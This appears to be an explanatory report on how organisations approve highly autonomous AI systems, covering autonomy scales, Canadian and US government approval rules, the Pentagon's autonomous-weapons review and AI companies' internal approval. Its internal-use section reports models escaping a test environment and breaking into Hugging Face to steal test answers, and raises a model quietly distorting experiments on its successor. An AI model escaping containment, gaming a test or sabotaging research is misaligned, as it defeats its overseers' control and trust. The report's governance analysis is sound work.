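# Who approves the most autonomous AI decisions, and how review bodies work

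## What is the highest tier of AI autonomy, and what is being approved?

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a large language model, that uses tools to run code, edit records, send messages or move money. The term has no standard definition. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate such systems, quotes different definitions from two leading developers. OpenAI stresses that agents accomplish tasks independently, while Anthropic stresses that the language model directs its own process and tool use. Under either definition, a person no longer directs each step, so an organisation that uses agents has to decide how much they may do without direction.

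AI decisions can be sorted into autonomy tiers by how much the system may do without a person's agreement. In the highest tier, the system decides and acts without a human approving each act. The system's owners still need an approver's permission to let it work this way. The approver is a person or body that can refuse the request. A review body, such as a risk committee, may examine the request and either decide it or advise the approver.

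Most organisations that deploy agents probably have no formal classification of autonomy and decide ad hoc, according to an estimate by Reavis (2026) in *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI*. Reavis heads the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, and bases the estimate on conversations with practitioners and on unnamed surveys, so it is an informed impression.

### Scales of autonomy

Engineers were grading autonomy long before language models existed. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed how people control underwater vehicles and manipulators remotely. Most later scales descend from their ten levels of automation. The car industry's standard has six levels. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must keep watching the road.

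The most widely borrowed autonomy scale for AI agents comes from Feng, McDonald and Zhang's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025). They define autonomy as how far an agent's designers intend it to work without its user's involvement, and they name each of five levels after the role left to the user. Their running example keeps the same model, tools and request at every level. In it, a user wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

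At L1 the user is an operator, who plans the research and does the searching while the agent suggests queries and summarises on demand. At L2 the user is a collaborator, who edits the agent's draft plan, keeps some of the tasks and can take over the rest at any time. At L3 the user is a consultant. The agent does the work and asks for direction, and the user can comment or pause it but cannot take control. At L4 the user is an approver, whom the agent contacts only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants a sign-off on a consequential step. At L5 the user is an observer, who receives a finished report and can only read the agent's activity logs or press an emergency off-switch. Feng and colleagues concede that the risks of L5 may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They make exceptions for closed test environments and for material so complex that a user's interventions would make the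 result worse.

Because the same agent can run at any of the five levels, autonomy on this view is a design decision, separate from capability. The test that Feng and colleagues propose for measuring autonomy fits this view badly, because it finds the least help an agent needs, which is a measure of capability. An evaluator first runs the agent alone on a set of tasks and rates it L5 if it reaches a chosen success rate. If it falls short, the evaluator adds approvals, then consultation, and so on until it succeeds. The agent's owner might still have good reason to keep it at L2, even if the test rates it higher.

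Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, score an AI system's capability separately from the autonomy it is allowed. Their scheme, written for the oil company ExxonMobil, has five capability levels (C1 to C5) and five levels of allowed autonomy (A1 to A5). A system's capability limits how much autonomy it can be allowed. Reviewers then decide whether the risk is acceptable at a given autonomy level, and move to a lower level if it is not. If even A1 is too risky, the developers have to redesign the system.

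| Level | Feng and colleagues: role of the user | Zheng and colleagues: what the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator: plans and directs the work | Run one bounded task when a person calls it |
| 2 | Collaborator: shares the work, can take over | Advise; people carry out every action |
| 3 | Consultant: gives feedback and preferences | Carry out a workflow under supervision, with approval, reversibility or other mitigation |
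| 4 | Approver: clears obstacles, signs off consequential steps | Pursue a goal within fixed constraints, with no approval of single actions |
| 5 | Observer: reads logs, holds the off-switch | Make and carry out decisions within policies that people authorised beforehand |

The two scales differ at level 4. An L4 agent needs a person's approval before a consequential step, whereas an A4 agent can take even an irreversible step without approval, though people remain available for exceptions. Reavis's scale, which has six levels starting from zero, places an agent that approves expenses up to $1,000 and passes larger ones to a person at Level 3. Zheng and colleagues would probably call it A4. On the scale of Feng and colleagues, it fits neither L4 nor L5 well, because nobody approves the small expenses but a person still handles the large ones. A level number therefore means little without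 its scale, and it is safer to ask whether a person must approve an action before it happens.

Some arrangements that look like oversight belong in the highest tier because no human approves the agent's actions. *Recursive Governance* (2026), a proposal for scoring the risk of agents in finance, includes one level of autonomy at which actions go ahead after a timeout unless a human intervenes, and another at which a human reads the action logs once a day. Someone who reads the log the next day may catch errors but has not approved the actions. Feng and colleagues also allow the "user" to be another AI agent, so an L4 agent has no human approving its actions if a second AI system gives all the sign-offs.

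In both of ExxonMobil's published cases, the agent has less autonomy than its capability would allow. One agent finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It has capability C4, but reviewers hold it at A3 because an unsupervised repair job could corrupt the systems that use the data. The other helps engineers who go through about 20,000 field reports a year. It could work at A3 but only gives advice (A2), because nobody can undo a wrong equipment size once the equipment is down a well. The cases show reviewers applying the framework, but Zheng and colleagues go further and take them as a demonstration that it manages risk. They give no incident rates for either system, and they leave for future work how consistently different teams assign levels.

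### Autonomy and impact

Both ExxonMobil decisions depended on impact, which is how much harm a wrong decision would do. No autonomy scale measures impact, because autonomy is how much the system does alone. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives some idea of how the two combine in real use. The company sampled 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool) by agents running on its Claude models, had Claude rate each from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, and averaged the ratings over clusters of similar actions. The examples below come from that study, and "high" means high for the sample.

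| | Low impact | High impact |
|---|---|---|
| Low autonomy | Booking a restaurant table (autonomy 3 to 4) | Moving containers of metallic sodium in a laboratory (risk 4.8, autonomy 2.9) |
| High autonomy | Checking that computer systems are running (risk 1.1, autonomy 8.0) | Planting hidden code that steals access keys (risk 6.0, autonomy 8.0) |

If an organisation sends every high-autonomy case to its most senior approver, that person reviews the routine system check while a line manager reviews the sodium work. If it sorts by impact alone, as Canada's federal government does with its impact levels, the sodium work and the key theft go to the same approver, even though a person is closely directing the first and nobody is directing the second. The sodium work needs a competent person at the controls, while an agent that handles access keys unsupervised needs limits that work without human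 monitoring.

The scores warrant some caution because Anthropic could see individual calls but not the systems around them, and it believes that many of the riskiest clusters were evaluations. Autonomous cryptocurrency trading got a risk score of only 2.2, which would be too low for a live account, but the company cannot tell whether anyone executed the trades.

Several 2026 schemes score both impact and autonomy, but the two are hard to keep separate. In *Recursive Governance*, the business owner assigns an impact score from 1 to 10, which the chief risk officer or a delegate countersigns, and autonomy has a separate score from 1 to 5. But the benchmark for an impact of 10 is write access to a trading or credit system "with no human-in-the-loop confirmation", so the lack of human confirmation counts toward both scores.

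Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, worry about a different error, which is that averaging can hide a serious risk. They score an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including reversibility, data sensitivity and "blast radius", the number of people a failure would reach. An agent with eleven scores of 1 and a single 3 averages 14/12, or about 1.17, well under the 1.5 at which their medium tier begins. They therefore add a rule that any single 3, or L5 autonomy on the scale of Feng and colleagues, puts the agent in the top risk tier. The rule catches an agent whose only serious risk is that its actions are irreversible. It also puts the harmless system check in the top tier, purely because nobody supervises it, and each such case takes up time that reviewers could have spent on a dangerous one.

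### One act, a class of acts, or a whole system

"Approval" can mean different things. In per-action approval, a person agrees to a particular act before the system carries it out, as when an agent drafts an email and waits for permission to send it. Standing approval permits a whole class of acts within stated limits, such as all expenses up to $1,000. An organisation can also approve the release of a model or system, which lets people inside or outside the organisation use it.

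Some approvals are hard to classify as per-action or standing. At Reavis's Level 2, a person approves a plan and the agent then carries it out. If the plan lists forty changes to a program and the person has read them, this is per-action approval in bulk. If the plan is to work through today's queue of customer requests, the person has in effect given a standing approval for the day, because nobody has yet seen the actions it covers.

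Release and standing approval are separate decisions because the people making them have different information. A company that releases a coding agent cannot know whether a customer will give it access to payroll systems. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks for approval of every action by default, but users can turn this off. Among users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions run on full automatic approval; by 750 sessions, the share is above 40%. Users who choose this setting are giving standing approval without any review body, mostly to a tool on their own computer. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to monitoring the work. That seems plausible, but the most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing context or corrections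 (32%), so the figure is weak evidence that users are stopping harmful actions.

Approval of a whole system can also limit its autonomy. Feng and colleagues propose "autonomy certificates", in which an outside body (a government institute, a nonprofit or a company) certifies the highest level at which an agent may operate. The developer submits the agent with an "autonomy case", an evidence-backed argument that it will behave at that level and no higher, and the certifier runs its own tests. The certificate covers one set of technical specifications and one operating environment, and the developer must renew it if either changes.

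In the highest tier, approval has to cover a class of acts or a whole system, because a system that needs a person to agree to each act is by definition in a lower tier. An organisation can always choose to stay in a lower tier, and probably should for rare and grave acts. But when tasks are long or frequent, people soon can't keep up with the requests for approval. Anthropic found some form of human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones, and suggests that one reason is the larger number of steps in complex tasks.

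Someone who gives a standing approval decides before the cases exist, so they can examine only the limits, the test results and the arrangements for detecting problems, whereas someone who approves a single payment can look at the invoice. Zheng and colleagues make a similar point about A4, where failures come more often from faulty design or specification than from mistakes in execution.

### An invented example: the insurer's claims agent

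In an invented example, an insurer wants an AI agent to pay or refuse household claims of up to $5,000, with no person approving each one. About 400 such claims arrive every working day. No single decision can do the insurer much damage. But if the agent gets one claim in a hundred wrong, it makes four wrong decisions a day and about 1,000 in a year of 250 working days, with up to $5 million at stake. The approver is responsible for all of those errors, so what matters is the combined impact of the whole class of decisions. A standing approval has to fix six things before the agent starts work.

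- Permitted acts. The agent may pay a claim, refuse it or ask the customer for documents. It may not cancel a policy or change its price.
- The money limit. This is $5,000 for all claims arising from one event, or a customer could split a $9,000 loss in two. A cap on total daily payments limits what a software fault or a ring of fraudsters can cost before anyone notices.
- Excluded cases. Claims that involve an injury, suspected fraud or an existing complaint go to staff, whatever the amount.
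- Monitoring. The approval names who checks finished decisions, how many and how soon. Refusals need the closer look, because a customer who was wrongly paid shows up in the accounts and one who gave up does not.
- Stop authority. A named person on each shift can halt the agent without asking the manager whose costs it is cutting, and staff then take over the open claims. Reavis suggests a milder step as well: when something looks abnormal, the agent drops automatically to a level at which a person approves each act.
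- An expiry date. After six months, say, the permission ends unless the approver renews it. A new model, a new tool or a new type of policy ends it sooner, on the same reasoning as the autonomy certificates.

An agent can still break these terms after they are written down. Reavis insists on technical enforcement, which here means a payment system that rejects a transfer of $5,001 whatever the agent has concluded. Exclusions are harder to enforce because software or a person must first recognise that a claim involves an injury.

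By signing, the approver accepts the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with all of this in place. For the insurer, this is largely the risk that the agent will refuse valid claims from customers who never appeal.

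## Who approves the highest tiers in government?

Unlike insurers, public officials mostly cannot choose who approves an automated system, because published rules fix who must agree to it and what evidence that person needs. Three sets of rules are detailed enough to follow step by step: Canada's directive on automated administrative decisions, the US memorandum on AI in civilian agencies, and the US directive on autonomous weapons. Canadian officials start by asking how much harm a decision could do. US civilian agencies ask whether an AI output is the main basis for a consequential decision, and the Pentagon asks whether a weapon can choose its own targets.

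### Canada: approval by impact level

The Government of Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies to any system that a federal department uses to make an administrative decision about a client or a related assessment. Administrative decisions are those that affect a person's legal rights, privileges or interests. The directive applies whether the system replaces an official's judgement or only assists it. Departments need not apply it to systems in a test environment. It also does not apply to systems that they built or bought before April 2020, according to the 2023 text reproduced in AGORA's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making (Canada)*, part of an online archive of AI rules.

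The department that wants the system first fills out the questionnaire in the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. It has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. Questions about data are worth the most (55 points), followed by those about effects on people's rights, health and finances, and on the environment (52). Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover what the department is doing to manage the risks, including whom it consulted, how it protects privacy and whether a client can challenge a decision.

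A department deducts 15% from its risk score if it earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, which means 62 of 77, and deducts nothing if it earns fewer. The result, as a percentage of the maximum risk score, determines which of four impact levels applies.

The table below combines the current score bands with the requirements from the version of the directive that applied from April 2023 to June 2025.

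| Level | Score | Outside review (2023 text) | Who decides the case (2023 text) | Who approves the system (2023 text) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I, little or no impact | 0–25% | None | The system may decide alone | No approval to operate |
| II, moderate | 26–50% | At least one expert | The system may decide alone | No approval to operate |
| III, high | 51–75% | At least one expert | A person makes the final decision | Deputy head |
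| IV, very high | 76–100% | At least two experts | A person makes the final decision | Treasury Board |

A deputy head is the most senior civil servant in a department, and the Treasury Board is a committee of cabinet ministers. The approvers in the last column are from the 2023 list. The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025, partly to strengthen senior-level accountability, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. A department seeking approval now has to find its approver in the amended text.

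Drafts are an equally unreliable guide to the current rules. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed that the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme, or another senior official, should approve the assessment as well as complete it. The same official would also approve a summary of how the system is fair, effective and transparent, and send it to the Treasury Board's secretariat before launch. The government's current instructions for the questionnaire tell departments to "review, approve and update" their assessments, and confirm that human involvement still increases with the level. But the clause numbering has changed since the draft, so the rest of it may have changed too.

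Under the 2023 text of Canada's directive, systems with greater impact needed more senior approval. But a system at Level III or IV could not make the final decision, so the deputy head and the Treasury Board were approving systems that left that decision to a person. A system could decide alone only at Levels I and II, where the directive required no approval to operate. At those levels, the assistant deputy minister who completed the assessment was in practice answerable for the system. Canada dealt with high-impact decisions mainly by requiring a person to make them, which is a stronger safeguard than senior approval if that person really examines the case.

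The 15% deduction could move a project from Level III to Level II, which under the 2023 text removed the requirements for a human decision and for the deputy head's approval. For example, a project with 90 risk points has 53% of the maximum, which puts it at Level III. If it also has 62 mitigation points, its score falls to 76.5, or 45%, and it drops to Level II. The deduction had the same effect on any project with roughly 86 to 99 risk points. At the top of the scale, a project that earns the deduction needs about 89% of the risk points to reach Level IV, instead of 76%.

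The deduction gives departments a reason to build safeguards early, but most safeguards make a wrong decision less likely or easier to correct, not less serious for the person affected. The sharp cutoff at 62 points also makes the outcome depend on a single answer. And the department fills in the questionnaire about its own project, and is told to choose the lowest-scoring option whenever it doesn't know the answer. This instruction is cautious for the mitigation questions, but on the risk questions, a department that hasn't found out how its system affects disabled clients, for example, could score lower than one that has found out and reports a problem.

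Several checks make it harder for a department to answer the questionnaire too optimistically. The department completes it at the start of design and again before launch, when the answers must describe the system as built. It must publish the final version on the government's open-data portal. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, significant changes to a system call for a new assessment. From Level II upwards, outside experts review the project, although the department selects them, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. Under the 2023 text, they could come from universities, other public bodies, research organisations or contractors, and a department could avoid consulting them by publishing the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal. The 2023 text also required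 the department to consult its lawyers from the concept stage and to test the data and model for bias.

The 2023 text gave no official a general power to waive these requirements, but it excluded test systems, older systems, and the Auditor General, the Privacy Commissioner and other officers who report to Parliament. Statutes or cabinet orders could exclude more institutions. The public record consists of the published assessments and the experts' reports or summaries. These show what level a system received and why, but the 2023 text did not require a deputy head or the Treasury Board to publish reasons for approving the system.

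### US civilian agencies: one threshold, and a waiver inside the agency

American civilian agencies work under Memorandum M-25-21, which the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, issued in April 2025. The memo sorts uses of AI into only two categories, high-impact and not high-impact. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as civil rights, access to public services, health and safety, or critical infrastructure. OMB also lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact.

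Whether a use counts as high-impact depends largely on the words "principal basis". Suppose an agency's software gives each benefit claim a fraud score. If officials suspend payments mainly because the score is high, the use is high-impact even though a person orders every suspension. The agency can argue otherwise if officials treat the score as one clue among many. The threshold therefore covers a system in a low autonomy tier whose advice people simply follow, which a test based on formal autonomy would miss. Its weakness is that the agency must judge how much its own staff rely on the output, and an agency that has never measured this reliance is likely to underestimate it.

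For a high-impact use, the agency must test the system before deployment, write an impact assessment, monitor the system afterwards, train its operators, arrange human oversight and give those affected a way to appeal. A reviewer who did not help develop the system must examine the assessment before an official accepts the residual risk. This reviewer can work for the same agency, so they are independent of the project but not of the institution that has an interest in its success. The definition does not require a person to make the final decision, whereas Canada's 2023 text did at Levels III and IV.

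Each agency has a Chief AI Officer, a senior official who coordinates its use of AI. Large agencies also have an AI Governance Board under the deputy secretary or an equivalent official. The board brings together the heads of functions such as technology, budget and data, and sets direction across the agency. It does not generally have to approve each system before deployment, so in most cases the approval that matters is a lower-level official's decision to accept the risk.

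The Chief AI Officer can waive one or more of the required practices for a particular system after determining in writing that compliance would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations. The first ground covers cases such as a disaster, when delaying a tool to finish its paperwork could lead to deaths. The second doesn't require comparing risks, and an official under pressure to deliver could interpret "unacceptable impediment" very broadly. The officer also has a stake in the decision, because the job includes promoting AI in the agency. The main outside check is a requirement to report each waiver to OMB within 30 days.

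Small pilot projects have a separate exemption if the Chief AI Officer certifies and tracks them. For everything else, agencies had until April 2026 to document compliance and were to stop using systems that fell short. Their published inventories of AI uses are the natural place to look for waivers, but an agency can have zero waivers either because it complies with every practice or because it has decided that very little of what it does is high-impact. Interpreting a waiver count therefore requires knowing how many uses the agency presumed to be high-impact and then reclassified, and how many it is running as pilots.

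### US autonomous weapons: the exemptions

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually cited as Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon as one that can choose and attack targets by itself after someone has switched it on. Weapons that an operator supervises and can override also count, because they can fire without the operator's prior approval.

In a semi-autonomous weapon, an operator selects the individual targets or a "specific target group", and the software may do the rest, including finding candidates, ranking them and timing the shot. A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group, but a model of tank is not. The same drone is therefore semi-autonomous when an operator sends it against three tanks on a certain road, and autonomous when the operator sends it to destroy any tank of that model in a valley. This distinction separates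 per-action approval in bulk from standing approval more exactly than any of the scales for AI agents do.

The directive does not cover cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, mines or anything that is not a weapon system, so an AI agent that attacks computer networks without supervision needs no approval under it. For the weapons it does cover, the directive includes a flowchart with four questions.

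1. Does an earlier senior approval already cover the weapon, or will forces use it only as a semi-autonomous weapon?
2. Is it an operator-supervised system that fires only at materiel (equipment, as opposed to people), to defend staffed installations or crewed platforms against sudden or massed attacks?
3. Is it an operator-supervised system that fires only at materiel, to defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles or vessels?
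4. Does it apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, and only against materiel?

A project continues under the ordinary acquisition rules if any of the four answers is "yes", and goes to senior review if all four are "no". A ship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles while a sailor watches is exempt from that review, and many counter-drone defences probably are too. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that counter-drone defences have their own approval deadlines. The drone hunting tanks in the valley needs senior review. Any new autonomous weapon for use against people also needs it, even if the weapon is non-lethal, because questions 2 to 4 concern only materiel.

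Exempting defensive systems makes sense because a crew under missile attack may have seconds to respond, a missile is easier to identify than a combatant, and shooting one down by mistake kills nobody. The last reason is weaker when the "materiel" is an aircraft or boat with people aboard, because the exemption depends on the type of target and not on whether anyone is inside.

The armed service developing the weapon is the first to answer the four questions. It can ask the department's working group on autonomous weapons for advice, but the directive does not require it to. The under secretary for acquisition must ensure that the department's guidance calls for a written record of each exemption, ideally once before development and again before fielding. Field commanders must not use or modify an exempt weapon in a way that takes it outside the exemption, unless the weapon has senior approval.

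### US autonomous weapons: the senior review

A weapon that needs review must be approved twice. Before formal development, three officials must approve it: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second most senior officer in the US military. Before the weapon is fielded, or made available for operational use, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. All three officials must agree each time, so any one of them can stop a weapon. This rule is demanding even compared with the EU's requirement that two people verify certain biometric identifications.

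At the first review there is little to test, so the three officials examine the design and plans. They verify that commanders will be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its operators intend. If it cannot, it must break off or ask for further input. The design must account for risks to people and objects that are not targets. The officials also need test plans and a preliminary legal review.

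By the second review, the service must have shown that its training, doctrine and controls work, and must have tested the weapon under realistic conditions, including the countermeasures an enemy might use. The legal review must be complete. The officials also check that someone will monitor the weapon for changes in its surroundings, data or use, and that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour.

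The hardest item to judge is whether the level of human judgement is "appropriate". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) quotes a 2018 government paper in which officials called "appropriate" "a flexible term" with no single level for every context. A human decision about when, where and why to use the weapon can be enough, without manual control. A fixed standard would fit badly because a missile defence differs so much from a drone that hunts for targets. But without one, the review is only as strict as the three people conducting it, and an outsider reading their decision would struggle to show that it was wrong.

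The working group prepares the cases and advises the three senior officials, but has no vote. It includes representatives of the three under secretaries, the department's general counsel, its chief digital and AI officer, its director of operational testing, and four parts of the Joint Staff, including the chairman's lawyers. The under secretary for policy appoints its chair. Only federal employees and serving members of the armed forces may belong to it.

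An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ "substantially" from what the officials approved. The directive gives no measure of "substantially", which is awkward for weapons that run on machine learning. The senior officials must confirm that engineers can reprogram a weapon rapidly, yet each reprogramming could in principle produce an algorithm that needs two new approvals. In practice, most updates probably go through only new testing, which is required after much smaller changes. An approval also has no expiry date, so a weapon whose software never changes can stay in service on an old approval unless someone notices that its surroundings have changed.

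The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Any of the four officials who take part in the reviews can request the waiver, which can cover both the review before development and the one before fielding. Other parts of the directive still require the weapon to be tested and reviewed for legality. The directive does not define "urgent" or set a time limit on waivers.

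### How often does the weapons review happen?

In 2019, seven years after the directive was first issued, the Pentagon stated that no weapon had yet required the senior review. It has since refused to disclose whether that has changed. The Congressional Research Service writes that senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States is developing or has developed autonomous weapons of this kind.

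The count of zero in the 2019 statement is consistent with two explanations, which have opposite implications for whether the rule was working. The military may have built nothing that qualified, perhaps because having to persuade three senior officials deterred the services from proposing it. Or the exemptions and definitions may have been broad enough for every real project to avoid review.

Congress has started to collect better evidence. According to the Congressional Research Service, successive annual defence acts have required the secretary of defense to notify the defence committees of any change to the directive within 30 days, to send them a yearly report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029, and to notify Congress of any waiver. The public may still learn little, because these reports go to legislators.

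A recent audit gives indirect evidence of how projects prepare for such reviews. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, some of which identify targets. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four of the ten officials said their project's requirements did not align with the department's responsible-AI tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. The office that teaches staff about the tenets had filled three of its ten posts. The sample was small, some projects were at an early stage, and the audit did not examine the senior review. However, the three officials who conduct that review must verify a monitoring arrangement before a system is fielded,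 so a team that does not know whether it will have one is not ready for the review.

### The order to rewrite the directive

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump issued on 5 June, orders the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year after that. The update is meant to ensure "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, and to keep up with the technology. The memorandum contains no instruction to keep, drop or change the senior review, the exemptions or the waiver.

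The 90 days ended on 3 September. The update was still pending in late July, when Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* for revising the directive's definitions without replacing them. The Pentagon does not appear to have publicly announced a new version since. The 2023 text is therefore the safest guide to who approves, though a new version could change that at short notice.

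NSPM-11 also addresses whether AI suppliers can refuse military uses of their systems. Earlier in 2026, the AI company Anthropic asked for contractual assurances that the military would not use its models in fully autonomous weapons or to surveil Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted that the company allow any use the Pentagon considered lawful, and the dispute went to court, according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). In the memorandum, Trump tells national security agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can block, disable or secretly alter an AI system on which American personnel depend. A contractual veto would have made the supplier a second approver outside the government. The policy leaves the decision with the chain of command alone, which makes internal review more important.

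The memorandum also allows waivers, but for contracts. Agencies are to end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate its policies, but an agency head may make exceptions. Each exception can last at most one year, and the agency head must personally report it in writing to two White House advisers within 30 days. These terms are stricter than the Pentagon's terms for fielding an autonomous weapon without senior review.

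Trump also ordered a new policy for AI in national security systems, which M-25-21 does not govern. The new policy must match the civilian requirements as far as "appropriate". If its drafters follow that instruction closely, intelligence agencies could get a threshold and waiver similar to the civilian ones for systems that are not weapons.

### What triggers approval, and what avoids it

Suppose a public agency, rather than a private insurer, ran the agent that pays or refuses household claims of up to $5,000. Under Canada's 2023 text, the requirements would depend on the agent's score. At Level II, the agent could decide alone without approval to operate. At Level III, the deputy head would have to approve it and a person would have to make each final decision, so the agent would no longer be in the highest tier of autonomy. A US agency would almost certainly have to treat the use as high-impact,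 but after testing, independent review and acceptance of the risk, the agent could still decide claims by itself, with some other form of human oversight.

Canada requires a more senior approver as the possible harm grows, while the Pentagon's weapons rule requires senior review based on the weapon's autonomy. Each approach misses cases that the other would catch. In Canada, an unsupervised system with a modest impact score can make thousands of decisions without senior approval, even though their combined effect may be large. Under the weapons rule, targeting software that proposes hundreds of strikes a day is exempt from senior review as long as an operator formally selects each target, however quickly. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls for the Pentagon to treat the software that fuses sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right.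 That would bring more of this software under the directive. But if an operator still chose the targets, the weapon would remain semi-autonomous and exempt, so the Pentagon would have to change the exemption as well as the definition to require senior review.

In all three regimes, the organization responsible for a project first decides whether it needs senior approval. A Canadian department scores its own questionnaire, a US agency judges whether an output is a principal basis for its decisions, and an armed service applies the flowchart to its own weapon. Senior approvers see only the cases referred to them, so adding a fourth under secretary to the weapons review would not affect a weapon that the service had already classed as defensive.

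An exemption can remove far more cases from review than a waiver can, without a senior official's decision. For a weapon, the only record of an exemption may be a note in the programme's acquisition file. Waivers attract more attention because a named official has to sign and report each one, and every weapon waiver now goes to Congress.

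## Who approves the most capable systems inside AI companies?

Like the Canadian departments and the armed services, AI companies classify their own systems, and the classification determines who has to approve them. The companies have no formal tiers of autonomy and instead approve models and their uses. They come closest to approving the highest tier of autonomy when they let a model do research inside the company on its own. According to what OpenAI and Anthropic have published, the chief executive or a designee makes such decisions at OpenAI, and the chief executive and one colleague normally make them together at Anthropic.

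### Why internal use needs an approver

A model can do damage before any customer has access to it. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, one of them unreleased, had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to a test. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes a slower danger. A model that writes most of a company's internal code, as Claude does at Anthropic (over 80%), could quietly distort the experiments that shape its successor.

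Employees also give internal models wide access. At OpenAI, this can include the internet and the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Approval for internal use is therefore a standing approval, much looser than the one the insurer gave its claims agent. It covers almost anything staff might ask for, so the limits have to come from permissions, monitoring and sandboxes (isolated environments where a model can run code).

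### Anthropic: two executives decide

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, took effect on 8 July. Under the policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that explains what its models can do, how they might cause a catastrophe, which safeguards are in place and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. The report covers every public model and the riskiest internal ones, including any that Anthropic uses for "large-scale, fully autonomous research".

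Internal experts draft the report, and colleagues look for gaps in its reasoning. The draft and comments then go to the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who is in charge of implementing the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development and deployment go ahead. They then send the report, the internal feedback and their decision to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust elects a majority of the board, according to Fortune's October 2026 report on the company's share structure.

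Anthropic does not issue a Risk Report with each new model, so a research agent can start work months before a report covers it. The Responsible Scaling Officer appears to approve the agent's initial use, since that role includes approving development and deployment decisions. If Anthropic determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than any it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days of that determination and re-examine the decision to deploy the model in its next Risk Report. The policy sets no deadline for making the determination.

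The board and the trust become approvers only when "marginal risk" plays a major role in the case for going ahead. In a marginal-risk argument, Anthropic compares its models with those of its rivals and claims, for example, that a model that could help someone build a weapon adds little danger if a competitor already sells one. Each company can be right about this and the industry can still reach a dangerous point, because every release becomes part of the baseline that justifies the next one. It therefore makes sense to involve people who do not run the business. However, the RSO makes the judgement calls about how to interpret the policy, which presumably include whether the argument's role was "major". If so, one of the two people whose power the exception limits would decide whether it applies, although the board and the trust could object when they received the report.

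### When Anthropic must bring in outsiders

Outside review of a Risk Report is required only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version omits so much that readers could not meaningfully judge the conclusions. Anthropic considers the capability condition met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI-driven research has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. The RSO, the CEO, the board or the trust can each declare that the omissions are extensive enough to meet the second condition.

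The first condition depends on Anthropic's own assessment of its models. In February, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the research threshold. It added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

Since April 2026 the trust has been able to call for an outside review of any Risk Report, even when the rules do not require one, and Anthropic needs its approval for the choice of reviewers. Reviewers may have no financial interest in Anthropic and no close personal ties to its staff, and their organisation should not depend entirely on AI companies for its income. They get the report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. By then the CEO and the RSO have normally made their decision. A critical review could embarrass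 the company or prompt the trust to act, but it would not delay a launch. Anthropic says it will try to move towards finishing outside reviews before the board and the trust begin theirs.

### OpenAI: one executive decides

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, tracks AI capabilities in biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. A model has "High" capability in an area if it significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, and "Critical" capability if it creates a new kind of threat. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before deploying a High model, and both before deploying and while developing a Critical one. The rules also cover significant agents that only employees use, if those agents substantially extend what AI systems can do.

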